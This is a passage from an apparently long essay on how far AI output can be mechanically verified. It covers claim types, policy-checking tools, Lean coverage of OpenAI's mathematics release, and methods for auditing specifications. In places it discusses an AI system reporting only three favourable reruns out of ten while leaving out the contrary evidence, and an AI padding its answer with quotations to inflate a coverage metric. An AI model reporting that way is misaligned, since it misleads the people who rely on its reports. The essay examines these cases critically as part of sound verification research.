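A short specification isn't always easy to inspect, though. Access-control policies are formal rules that determine who can use which files and services in a cloud system. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) tested how well people review changes to these policies. On the hardest part of the task, accuracy was 39%. It rose to 93% when a tool gave the reviewers a readable description of the requests a policy allows, which it had checked against the policy. The difficulty remains when a language model writes the policy, because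 someone still has to find out what the policy allows.

### Claims sorted by form

In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five positive fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin refuted this in 1966 with four:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Euler claimed that four positive fifth powers can never add up to another fifth power. The equation 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵ disproves this, and anyone can confirm with a calculator that both sides equal 61,917,364,224. The claim that such numbers exist is easy to check once someone supplies them. Euler's claim was about all positive whole numbers, so if he had been right, a checker would have needed a proof rather than a single calculation.

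The form of a claim affects what a program can do with it in other cases too:

| Form | Example | Best available check | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is an x", with x supplied | Some payment appears twice, namely number 4471 | Test x | Whether x is what the reader has in mind (it could be two instalments) |
| "For all x", with a proof | The merge algorithm never loses a payment | Check the proof | Whether the formal statement covers every case the reader means |
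| "There is no x" in a closed collection | No payment in the March ledger is negative | Test every item | Whether the collection is complete |
| "There is no x" in the open world | No study has found that the drug raises blood pressure | Search named databases, recording the date and search terms | Studies that are elsewhere or use other words |
| Statistical | The new version fails less often than the old one | Recompute the estimate and its margin of error | Whether the sample resembles real use |
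| Causal | The update caused the fault | Run the old and new versions on the recorded inputs | Other causes, and whether the rerun matches the original conditions |
| Predictive | The patch will prevent losses next month | Record the prediction and compare it with the outcome | Everything, until the outcome is known |
| Interpretive | The policy entitles this passenger to a refund | Derive the refund from a formal version of the policy | Whether that version is the right reading |
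| Evaluative | The patch is well written | Measure agreed features, such as length | Whether those features amount to good writing |
| Relevance or completeness | These are all the facts that matter | Compare them with a checklist written beforehand | Whether the checklist has everything that matters |

Some checks can refute a claim but can't establish it. For example, a single study that found higher blood pressure refutes the claim that no study has found it, and a program can confirm that the study contains the result. But searching three databases and finding no such study doesn't establish the claim, however careful the search is.

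Predictions often come with a simulation, which can be mistaken for a check. Eigner and colleagues point out that a simulator's result establishes a solution to the model it ran, but not that the model and its settings are the ones the researcher described. A simulation of next month's payments can run without errors and still assume the wrong number of customers.

Evaluative claims probably fail the condition on inspection, even if they can be formalized. Miranda sees no reason in principle why a rich enough formal language could not express feelings, values and relationships, even love. But if some long formula captured what makes a friendship good, confirming that it did so would probably be much harder than judging a friendship one knows well. Miranda would probably accept this, since he thinks that knowing what we want may be the part we can't hand over.

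### The update of 3 March

The AI system's fifth sentence is that the update of 3 March caused the fault. On the facts given earlier, a simple query refutes it, because the first payment went missing on 27 February, four days before the update. To see what happens when the dates fit, suppose instead that the losses began on 3 March, and that the AI system supports its conclusion with four smaller claims:

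| Part | Check |
|---|---|
| The company installed the update at 14:05 on 3 March | Search the installation log |
| The first lost payment dates from 14:20 that day | Query the database |
| The update changed the code that merges payments | Compare the two versions of the code |
| The losses stopped on 9 March, when the company removed the update | Search the log and query the database |

The conclusion could still be false, even though all four parts pass and make it seem almost certain. Suppose an administrator also changed a database setting at 14:10 on 3 March, which made rows with equal keys come back in a different order. Both versions of the merge code lose payments when that happens. On 9 March the administrator restored the old setting during the same maintenance in which the company removed the update. Every part would still be true, but the update would have had nothing to do with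 the losses.

The four parts are true whether or not the update was to blame, so the checker would return the same four verdicts either way. Checking them more carefully can't help the company find out whether the update was the cause.

Running both versions on the recorded inputs is much better evidence. If the old version loses the same payments, the company would have lost them without the update. If only the new version loses them, the update probably made the difference. Some doubt remains because the sentence is about what would have happened on 3 March without the update, which nobody could record. The rerun may lack the heavy traffic or exact timing that triggered the fault.

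A rerun can also show that the losses occurred only when the update and the database setting were both in place. Whether the company should say the update caused the fault depends partly on whether its programmers could reasonably have relied on the old order. The manual's sentence about rows with equal keys suggests they couldn't, but what they could reasonably rely on is a judgement about responsibility.

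A checker could also test the step from the parts to the conclusion. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) turns each step of a language model's reasoning into logic and identifies the premises it uses. For the fifth sentence, one premise would have to be something like "nothing else that changed on 3 March could have caused the losses". Given that premise, a solver would accept the conclusion. This usefully exposes the assumption, but the four checks provide no support for it.

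AI systems already make claims like this at work. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes asking Claude why about 44 tests had stopped running, and Claude found that they disappeared when someone turned on a feature that morning. The finding may well be right, but the timing alone doesn't establish it. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, another Anthropic engineer, Alex Palcuie, describes a recurring failure in which requests and errors rise together, and Claude concludes every time that the company needs more servers. The real cause is the loss of a cache, a store of earlier computations, which forces the servers to repeat a lot of work. Palcuie has corrected Claude on this six or seven times. He adds that people make similar mistakes, such as blaming the software release that came just before the trouble started. Several faults can also overlap, as in Anthropic's 2025 case, where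 Willison counts three separate bugs close together.

### When the cause is known in advance

A program can check whether a claim about a fault's cause is correct if the researchers caused the fault themselves. For *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) created 754 faults of 57 types in two test systems and recorded what diagnostic tools would show for each. Eleven language models then investigated the recordings and chose a faulty component and a fault type from lists. The best scores were 78% on one system and 68% on the other.

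The researchers also scored the investigations. In one kind of fault, users report failed payments because a database has become read-only. A proper investigation follows the failure from the payment service to the order service it depends on, where the log shows the rejected writes. GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all the necessary evidence in 33.1% of cases on one system and 29.4% on the other. Those answers count as correct in the test, but in a real company, where nobody knows the answer beforehand, a reader would have too little reason to believe them.

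Free-text answers are harder to mark, even when the cause is known. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a model correctly reported that file uploads had failed but blamed a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database". The actual cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The answer still scored highly because the marking program gives credit for words shared with the reference answer, and most of those words described the symptoms.

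### True parts chosen to mislead

The parts of a claim can also all be true but chosen in a way that misleads. Suppose an AI system reruns ten days of payments through both versions of the billing program. The new version alone loses payments on three of the days, and both versions lose them on the other seven. The system reports only the three days and concludes that the update caused the fault. Anyone who repeats those three runs will get the same results. The seven omitted runs are the best evidence against the conclusion, but checking the reported runs won't reveal them.

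An omission can be unintentional. A system that stops investigating once it has a convincing explanation will also leave out whatever it would have found next.

If the company's software automatically logs every run, a program can check that each one appears in the report. This replaces a vague claim of completeness with a claim about a fixed set of runs. But the log can't show which runs the AI system should have tried. If the system never tested the effect of the database setting, its report can include every run and still miss the cause.

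### Translating policies into logic

Several projects try to make more claims checkable by translating them into a formal language. One of the most developed is Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for interpretive claims about company policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works, and a later version of the paper by An, Bayless and colleagues gives detailed results.

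Language models first translate a written policy into logical rules, which experts can inspect and correct. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, three language models separately translate the answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver then checks whether the rules and premises imply the conclusion. If they do, and the three translations agree, the verdict is Valid.

For example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot wrongly answers no. The low-season fee is $37.50. With a 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, she would pay $35.75. But the park also sells $15 of credit for $9. Using credit cuts her discount to 25%, which makes the fee $38.125 including processing. She can pay that with the credit and $23.125 in cash, so she spends $32.125, or $35.34 with tax. The solver found this combination and didn't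 return Valid, whereas two Claude models had accepted the chatbot's answer.

Even this small example depends on how the policy is interpreted. The policy taxes "the final expense", which the formal rules define as the $32.125 she spends. If the phrase means the $38.125 fee, she needs $35.94 and the chatbot was right. The solver can only apply the interpretation written into the rules.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In An and colleagues' main test, the service made 1,689 decisions. It returned Valid 179 times, and 10 of those verdicts were wrong. The researchers count the 10 errors against all 1,689 decisions, which gives a "soundness" of 99.4%. They chose this measure because companies that run chatbots want to know how often any request leads to a wrong approval. A service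 that rejected every answer would score 100%. The researchers acknowledge this and also report the share of correct answers the service approved, which was 14.9%. Someone who has just received a Valid verdict needs to know how often Valid verdicts are wrong, which in this test was 10 times out of 179, or 5.6%.

This "soundness" also differs from the soundness of a proof checker. The solver could have evaluated the formulas it received correctly in all ten cases, and the errors could have come from the translation of the policy or the answer.

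On the same test, a single language model with extended reasoning approved 55% of the correct answers, and 7.3% of its approvals were wrong. Translation into logic made approvals much rarer and only slightly more reliable. The test may be unfair to the service, because nobody had corrected the rules beforehand. The researchers also made most of the wrong answers by altering correct ones, so real errors may be easier or harder to catch.

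The main advantage of the logical version is that people can improve it. In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, several person-hours of corrections reduced wrong approvals from two to none on 62 test items and raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. Only 18 of the items should have failed, so the true error rate on such items could still be as high as about 15%. The work also exposed questions that logic couldn't answer. For example, the policy offers a possible refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it's unclear whether this covers passengers who travelled anyway, so someone has to decide what the airline meant.

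The rules can also leave out relevant facts of a case. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that the service might approve "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if the rules have no variable for whether a note is fake.

Claims about programs raise a similar problem. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) compares a language model acting as a judge with a system that gives a verdict only when it can support it with a proof. On 206 programs, half of them correct, the judge was wrong 58 times. The proof-based system was right in 92% of its verdicts, and the rest were wrong despite the proof, probably because of errors in translation. Most of the judge's errors were rejections of correct programs, and it accepted only 2 of the 103 faulty ones. The comparison therefore favours proofs less than the overall figures suggest if only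 false acceptances matter.

### Patents and cryptographic certificates

*Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) applies Lean to patents. A patent claim lists the elements of an invention, and a product literally infringes the claim only if it has all of them. A machine-learning program compares each element with documents about the product and scores the match between 0 and 1. Lean code combines the scores into a coverage figure from 0 to 100, and Lean's kernel checks the calculation.

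The scores themselves remain unverified. Suppose four equally important elements score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. In a simplified version of the calculation, coverage is 70. If the program wrongly gives the last element 0.9, coverage is 90, and the kernel accepts that calculation too. Koomullil compares the method to a verified calculator, which gets the arithmetic right whatever numbers the user enters. Machine-checked proofs cover this core calculation, but most theorems about other uses, such as checking whether a company is free to sell a product, have only informal proof sketches. The demonstration uses an invented patent claim, so its result can't be compared with a court decision.

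Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that AI agents attach a cryptographic proof to an action, such as paying an invoice, to show that it satisfies a formal rule. The method turns the rule into arithmetic in which 0 means true and any positive number means false. "a = b" becomes (a − b)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose a payment p must equal the invoice amount v, and the currency code c must be 1 or 2. The rule becomes:

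(p − v)² + (c − 1)²(c − 2)²

A payment of 500 on an invoice for 500 in currency 2 gives 0, so it satisfies the rule. A payment of 510 gives 100, so it fails. The agent then supplies a short proof that the result is 0. The company can check the proof without repeating the calculation and, in some versions, without seeing the private data behind it.

Such certificates could make the condition on records easier to meet, because the records could stay private. But Gabbay's paper is a proposal and reports no trials with working agents. He stresses that a certificate proves only the formal claim. It doesn't show that the rule is wise, that the program translating the rule into arithmetic has no bugs, or that the people running the proof system chose its settings properly.

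The private data may also be false. A forged invoice for 500 would satisfy the rule above, just as a real one would. The company could require the supplier to sign each invoice digitally, which would stop most forgeries. Someone who knows what the company ordered would still have to say whether it owes the money.

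## How much of what AI systems produce is covered

No published study appears to have measured *coverage*, the share of AI systems' claims that a faithful mechanical check settles. The closest work is a rough ranking by Eigner and colleagues. They judge that tools cover most claims that have an exact or formal check, such as identities, but only part of the claims that rest on numerical evidence, which include most results in statistics and simulation. They judge that tools cover none of the claims that need validation against data or that no tool can express.

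Putting a number on coverage means multiplying four shares, because a claim can drop out at four points:

coverage = (share of claims of a checkable kind) × (share of those that come with a specification) × (share of those whose specification is faithful) × (share of those that the checker can decide)

Each share applies only to the claims that remain after the previous step, so the product of the shares falls quickly. Four shares of 80% give a coverage of 41%.

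Data from *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) can be put into this formula. The paper introduces LeanTrail, a tool that finds which results in a paper a Lean project has proved. To test it, two annotators went through 98 definitions and theorems from the papers behind three projects. All 98 are of a checkable kind, so the first share is 1. The annotators found a Lean counterpart for 35 of them (36%). For 12 of those 35 (34%), the counterpart had the same meaning as the paper's version, and 7 of the 12 (58%) were complete, with no missing proofs. Coverage was therefore 7 out of 98, about 7%. The projects aren't a sample of AI output, so this figure can't be applied to AI systems in general. But someone who knew only that each paper had a Lean project would probably have guessed much higher.

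### What counts as one claim

The five sentences about the lost payments show how much the answer depends on the unit. Suppose the theorem, the test run, the quotation and the count all pass faithful checks, but nothing settles whether the 3 March update caused the fault.

| Unit | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 4 of 5 contain something a checker settles | 80% |
| Claim | 4 of 6, because "the patch repairs the fault" and "it passes all 212 tests" are separate claims | 67% |
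| Conversation | 0 of 1, because part of the answer remains open | 0% |
| Economic value | Whatever the four checked claims are worth to the company without the cause | Perhaps very little |

Which of these units is correct depends on the purpose. A publisher that wants to know how many references it can check automatically should count claims. A manager who wants to know how many of an AI system's answers need no human reader should count conversations, and will get a much lower number.

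Counting by claim also lets an AI system raise its coverage without providing more useful information, which matters if anyone uses coverage as a target. If the system adds 15 correct quotations from the manual to its answer, coverage rises from 4 of 6 claims (67%) to 19 of 21 (90%), but the company learns nothing more about its lost payments.

To measure the factual accuracy of long answers, researchers have to decide what counts as a claim. Early methods split a text into small statements and looked each one up, assuming that every statement could be verified. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable statements about events or states, and leaves out opinions, advice and hypothetical cases. The method in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) also accounts for ambiguity, extracting a claim only when the sentence's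 meaning can be determined with confidence.

The share of sentences that state something verifiable depends heavily on the text. Nearly every sentence in a biography does, but a reply to someone wondering whether to change jobs may contain hardly any such sentences. No single percentage can therefore describe AI output as a whole.

"Verifiable" in this research is also a much weaker property than "mechanically checkable". VeriScore searches the web for each claim and has a language model judge whether the results support it. That judgement may well be right, but it comes from another model, so it needs auditing too. The share of verifiable sentences is at best an upper bound on the first factor of the product.

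### What people use AI systems for

Usage studies give a better idea of the first factor, though they count messages or conversations rather than claims. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and several universities, classified messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans up to mid-2025. Nearly 80% of usage was for practical guidance, information seeking or writing. Computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages and mathematical calculation for about 3%.

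By contrast, Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 put computing and mathematical tasks at about a third of conversations on Claude.ai and nearly half of the traffic from businesses and developers who connect their own software to Claude. Coding agents have spread since both studies were done, so the share of programming in all AI output has probably risen.

These figures allow a rough estimate, though it is based on assumptions and is not a published measurement. The first factor counts only programming and mathematics as checkable. The second assumes that 45% of the claims come with a specification, which is about the share of papers with Lean code in OpenAI's mathematics release, described below. The third has a high value of 87%, also from that release, and a low value of 50%, because METR found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed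 their tests. The last factor is set to 1.

| Output | Checkable kind | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages, consumer plans | 7% | 2–3% |
| ChatGPT messages, if all information seeking also counts as checkable | 31% | 7–12% |
| Claude.ai conversations | 33% | 7–13% |
| Claude, business and developer traffic | Nearly 50% | 11–20% |

Most of the assumptions are generous. Few people who ask a chatbot for a short program supply tests, so 45% is probably far too high for them. The estimate also counts a coding conversation as a single checkable claim, when many also contain explanations of what caused a bug or advice on which design is better. The second row is especially generous because it assumes a program can settle questions about symptoms or local restaurants.

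The estimate could be too low because its first factor ignores the quotations, dates and figures that sometimes appear in writing and advice and that a program could check. Including them would raise the share of claims covered more than the share of conversations covered, since the advice around them would remain unchecked. Still, it seems unlikely that any reasonable version of the calculation would show that most of what people ask of a chatbot can be checked mechanically.

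### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Coverage should be highest in mathematics, because nearly every result is a precise statement and Lean already has a large library of definitions. The best-documented case is OpenAI's release of October 2026. The company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, published the results it judged significant enough. These came to 722 manuscripts in 372 *families*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result along with companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs.

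Published accounts give different figures for how much of this has been formalised:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 722 | Manuscripts released on 6 October |
| 719 | Manuscripts according to Eigner and colleagues, probably because OpenAI had withdrawn three |
| About 42% | "Top-line results" with a Lean formalisation, according to the repository |
| About 45% | Papers with some Lean code, according to Kevin Buzzard |
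| 290 | Theorems with Lean code, also according to Buzzard |

The figures roughly agree if the percentages refer to manuscripts. Of the 722 manuscripts, 42% is 303 and 45% is 325, while 290 is 40%. If the 42% referred to families, it would be only 156. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from rounding and from papers that share code or have code for only a minor result.

The repository's own records are also inconsistent. In October, *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveyed 38 families chosen because their problems are well known. Four of the results it lists as formalised are missing from the repository's catalogue of formalisations. One is a claimed solution to Naimark's problem in operator algebras, although the documentation reports that the Lean code covers this solution fully. Counting from the catalogue therefore gives a lower figure than counting from the files.

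The next factor is fidelity. As the section on formal statements mentioned, about 38 of the 290 theorems have Lean code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Xena gives the example of paper 194, which claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in all dimensions. The main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture. Buzzard still calls that an impressive achievement.

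Subtracting the 38 leaves 252 theorems, which is 87% of 290 and about 35% of the 722 manuscripts. Applying the same 87% to Buzzard's 45% gives about 39%. So about 35% to 39% of the manuscripts come with code that is at least intended to state the main result.

Even that is an upper limit, because code can state the main theorem but get a detail wrong. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes one manuscript whose result concerns a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape built by gluing triangles together. The Lean version leaves out "two-dimensional", as OpenAI acknowledges in its notes on the code. Someone still has to check whether the omission makes the theorem weaker.

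The amount of code doesn't show how much of the work is covered. One family of results in Xie's survey includes a claimed proof of the ionization conjecture, which limits how many extra electrons an atom can hold. Two companion results have Lean developments of 607 and 428 files, but the main result has none.

### Which results have Lean code

Of Xie's 38 families, 19 were labelled as having a formalised headline result, though Xie had inspected only part of the code for two of them. Five more had Lean code only for companion results or supporting lemmas. The 19 make up half of the families, which is somewhat better than 42%, perhaps because OpenAI formalised famous results first. But some famous results have no formal proof, including the claims that Hilbert's tenth problem is undecidable over the rational numbers and that the Hodge conjecture holds for an important class of shapes.

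Coverage can be much lower for a particular reader. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one was formally verified, according to his interview with New Scientist, cited in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Some unformalised results also depend on each other. According to Xie, the argument about Hilbert's tenth problem relies on two other results in the release, neither of which has been refereed. An error in either could invalidate the argument too.

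A mathematics paper also contains claims that Lean can't check, such as that nobody has solved the problem before. Xie lists several families where the closest earlier work is missing from the manuscript's references. For Naimark's problem, another mathematician had posted a solution two weeks before OpenAI's release, which the manuscript acknowledges. A kernel would accept the proof whether or not the problem had already been solved. So the first factor is a little below 1 even for a paper that is mostly theorems.

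### The three retracted papers

On 7 October, one day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers. OpenAI revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify hypotheses. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the sign error, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

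None of the three papers had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that formalised papers are safer. All three failed because of a single error, and since about 58% of the results have no formalisation, an error that struck at random would hit one of those more often than not. The better reason to trust a formalised result is that Lean's kernel would reject a proof broken by a sign error.

The retractions don't give an error rate for the other papers either. The rate of three in 722, or 0.4%, counts only errors that somebody found and OpenAI couldn't repair within a day. Andrew Sutherland, who later ran checks on the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results that Lean had not verified, which were more than half.

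Much of the checking on the formalised papers also remained undone. On 12 November Buzzard wrote that for many of them nobody had yet answered all four questions that later became the criteria for the Riemann Hypothesis proof. He had no reason to expect failures. Xie compiled nothing, and found that the repository's catalogue lists the review status as "unchecked". The last factor in the product is therefore unknown for this release. It may be close to 1, which would put coverage at a little over a third, but the share of papers that outsiders have confirmed is lower until someone runs the checks.

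Outsiders also can't check a proof they haven't seen. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it.

Mathematics is about as well suited to mechanical verification as a field can be, and OpenAI has more resources for formalisation than almost anyone. If only roughly a third of the results it chose have suitable Lean code, a company that deploys AI agents on ordinary work shouldn't expect mechanical checks to cover most of what they report.

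### What happens as formalisation gets cheaper

The share of results with Lean code will probably rise quickly. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes proof, and formalising and verifying it took 17 more, about a fifth as long. AI systems are also clearly getting better at hard formalisation problems. The best system on an early version of Lean's public leaderboard for these problems had solved 45, and a different system had solved 264 on a later version, though the scores aren't strictly comparable because the set of problems seems to have grown.

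Coverage is a product of factors that can each rise only to 1, so improving one factor can multiply coverage by at most one divided by that factor's present value. In OpenAI's release, formalising every paper would raise the share of results with formal code from 42% to 100%, which would increase coverage by a factor of up to 2.4. Making every existing formal statement match its paper would increase coverage by a factor of only 1.15. At present, missing code is a larger problem in mathematics than mismatched statements.

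Once nearly every paper comes with Lean code, coverage is limited by how faithfully the code represents the paper. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that formalised 20 papers on mathematical optimisation. Experts found 473 of the 494 formalised items, almost 96%, faithful to the source. But the papers have about 25 items each, so if errors fell independently, only about a third of the papers would have none. Real errors probably cluster in difficult papers, and many affect minor lemmas, so more than a third of the main theorems should be sound, though someone still has to find out which ones.

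Reading formal statements can also come to take less work, though probably not as quickly as writing them. Qiu and colleagues mention a theorem about Brownian motion that depends on 227 declarations. A selection tool narrows these to 14 for a person to review. *LeanReviewBench* itself tests whether models could take over the review. On its 197 cases from 18 Lean projects, the best model correctly judged whether the formal version matched the source 82.7% of the time. Always answering "no match" would score 56%. Another OpenAI model proposed the reference answers, and a person decided only the cases where that model was uncertain, so part of the score may reflect agreement between two related models.

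Making formalisation easier raises coverage much less for chatbots. As estimated above, about 7% of ChatGPT messages on consumer plans concern programming or mathematics. Even if every one of those had a perfect specification and a checker that always reached a decision, only about 7% of messages would be covered. Coverage could exceed that only if checkable claims made up a larger share of what chatbots produce, for example if people gave AI systems more of their routine calculations, or if systems answered factual questions with a figure linked to a database record.

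A developer can also raise coverage without checking more, by publishing less. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts verified in Lean first. If it had released only the 250 or so whose code states the main theorem, coverage would have been close to 100% at release. Mathematicians would have had far less unchecked material to read, but would have had to wait for the other two-thirds, most of which Sutherland expects to be correct or fixable.

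## How errors in a specification are found, and who must look for them

As more AI output comes with formal statements, tests and queries, people have more specifications to check. Several methods for finding errors work on theorems, tests, quotations and queries alike. Each misses some errors, so a careful auditor combines them.

### Fixing the specification before the work starts

The easiest precaution is to write down the exact condition before the AI system begins. For the billing company, this means defining "customers" and the period the count covers.

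Eigner and colleagues build their framework for checking AI-produced research around this step. They freeze the list of claims before any tool runs and settle common ambiguities with published default rules, such as treating a statistical test as two-sided unless the plan says otherwise. If two readings could lead to different verdicts, the tools check both as separate claims. The framework also requires a person's approval for ten acts, including adding a hypothesis, loosening a tolerance and reporting "verified" when the code has only compiled.

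Freezing a specification stops anyone from swapping it for an easier one, but it doesn't correct a mistake that was there from the start. If the company writes down the wrong period, every later step will use it. The framework therefore lets a person amend the specification as a new version, with the old one kept on record.

### Translating it back into plain language

Someone translates the specification literally back into ordinary words and compares this back-translation with the claim. This catches checks that cover less than they appear to. Eigner and colleagues give the example "the code checks the identity for a=2, b=3 only".

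A subtler case came up in a test of the claim that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. The MATLAB code wrote n as 6k + r and checked the six remainders from 0 to 5. The code stated only in a comment that these six cases cover every n, so the back-translation recorded that MATLAB had not checked this step. The step is correct, but its justification came from outside MATLAB.

Back-translation fails when a familiar term in the code has an unusual meaning. A reader who sees a database column called `paid_at` will probably write "the time of payment", even if the column records when the bank confirmed the payment. A reader who already knows the claim may also write what the code was supposed to mean, so it's better to show them the claim only after they have written the translation.

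### Changing one condition

An auditor can change one hypothesis, number or word and run the check again. If the change should alter the verdict but doesn't, the check doesn't depend on that item. To test a quotation check, the auditor can insert "not" into the quotation and see whether the search still reports a match. To test a test suite, the auditor can break the program on purpose, as a reviewer did to check the tests that Philipp's agents wrote.

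Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, describe a formal statement that would fail such a test. In complex analysis, a function has a logarithm on a region exactly when it is never zero there and it turns every loop in the region into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The AI-written version of the second condition introduces a loop in the region but never uses it. It requires only that some suitable loop exist, and a loop that never leaves its starting point always qualifies, so the condition remains true whatever loop the auditor substitutes.

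This method can't find a condition that is missing, because there is nothing to change. It also raises false alarms, since a condition may have no effect simply because the theorem holds without it.

### Deriving consequences and trying to prove the opposite

If a specification is right, known facts should follow from it. The company's query should return zero for 26 February, the day before the first loss. If it returns 40, the query is counting something else. An auditor can also assume the specification is wrong and look for a counterexample.

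One of Zhang and colleagues' statements shows how this works. The textbook version says that a nonempty set G of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. In other words, multiplying two members of G, or inverting one, always gives another member. The AI-written version has these two conditions and this conclusion:

```
A ∈ G → B ∈ G → A * B ∈ G
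A ∈ G → A⁻¹ ∈ G
1 ∈ G
```

The auditor starts with the simplest case, n = 1, where a matrix is a single number and the identity is 1, and tries very small sets. The set {0} is nonempty, and it is closed under products because 0 × 0 = 0. Although 0 has no inverse in ordinary mathematics, Lean's library gives every matrix without an inverse the default inverse 0, so {0} meets the second condition too. It satisfies every hypothesis but doesn't contain 1, so the formal statement is false.

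The repair is to require every matrix in G to be invertible. The proof is then short: take any A in G, note that A⁻¹ is also in G, and multiply them to get the identity. To make sure the repaired statement isn't trivial, the auditor removes one condition at a time and looks for a counterexample among ordinary numbers:

| Condition removed | A set that meets the others but doesn't contain 1 |
|---|---|
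| G is nonempty | The empty set |
| Every member is invertible | {0} |
| G is closed under products | {2, 1/2} |
| G is closed under inverses | {2, 4, 8, 16, …} |

Every condition matters. A careless repair, such as requiring G to be a subgroup of the invertible matrices, would have failed this test. The library's definition of a subgroup already requires it to contain the identity, so the theorem would still be true if the auditor deleted the conditions on products and inverses.

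The original fault is hard to see by reading. Two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the statement 6 and 10 out of 10. Three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2. A back-translation would probably have reproduced the textbook sentence, including the word "inverse".

Looking for a counterexample exposes only false statements. If the repaired version covered only matrices with rational entries, it would still be true, and no search would refute it. Someone would have to notice that it doesn't cover a matrix containing √2.

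### Having two parties write it independently

Two people or systems can each write the specification from the same claim without seeing the other's work. For formal statements, a program can then try to prove that each version implies the other. If the versions disagree, at least one is wrong or the claim is ambiguous.

Comparing specifications to find errors is an older practice than AI-written proofs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an earlier project whose members wrote two formal specifications and checked them against each other before anyone wrote the software. Agreement is reassuring if people who work separately make different mistakes, and Knight and Leveson's own experiment tested that assumption.

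Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

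Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But several often failed on the same test, and in some cases eight failed together. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes Knight and Leveson as rejecting, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had described it inaccurately.

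Shared mistakes greatly reduce the value of a second version. If two writers each misread 5% of claims independently, both misread the same claim 0.25% of the time. If half of each writer's errors are on claims that everyone misreads, such as those with an awkward boundary case, both are wrong at least 2.5% of the time, ten times as often.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about specifications, because all 27 students worked from the same one. An error in it could have made every program wrong. Still, writing a specification also involves boundary cases and ambiguous words, so there is little reason to expect different people's errors in specifications to be more independent than their errors in programs.

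Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, which removes the main historical obstacle. But they may make independence harder to achieve, since models trained on similar data could misread a specification in the same way. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Much of this agreement arose because the translations were good, but it left the second judge little chance to catch the first one's mistakes.

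Two versions are therefore more useful for signalling a possible error than for settling the answer by vote. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs run side by side and the system disconnects if their outputs differ too much. An auditor can likewise compare two specifications and, if they differ, stop to find out why.

### How well automatic judges find unfaithful statements

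*Beyond Compilation* provides the most detailed measurement of how often AI-written formal statements express the intended meaning. Zhang and colleagues had eight AI systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10.

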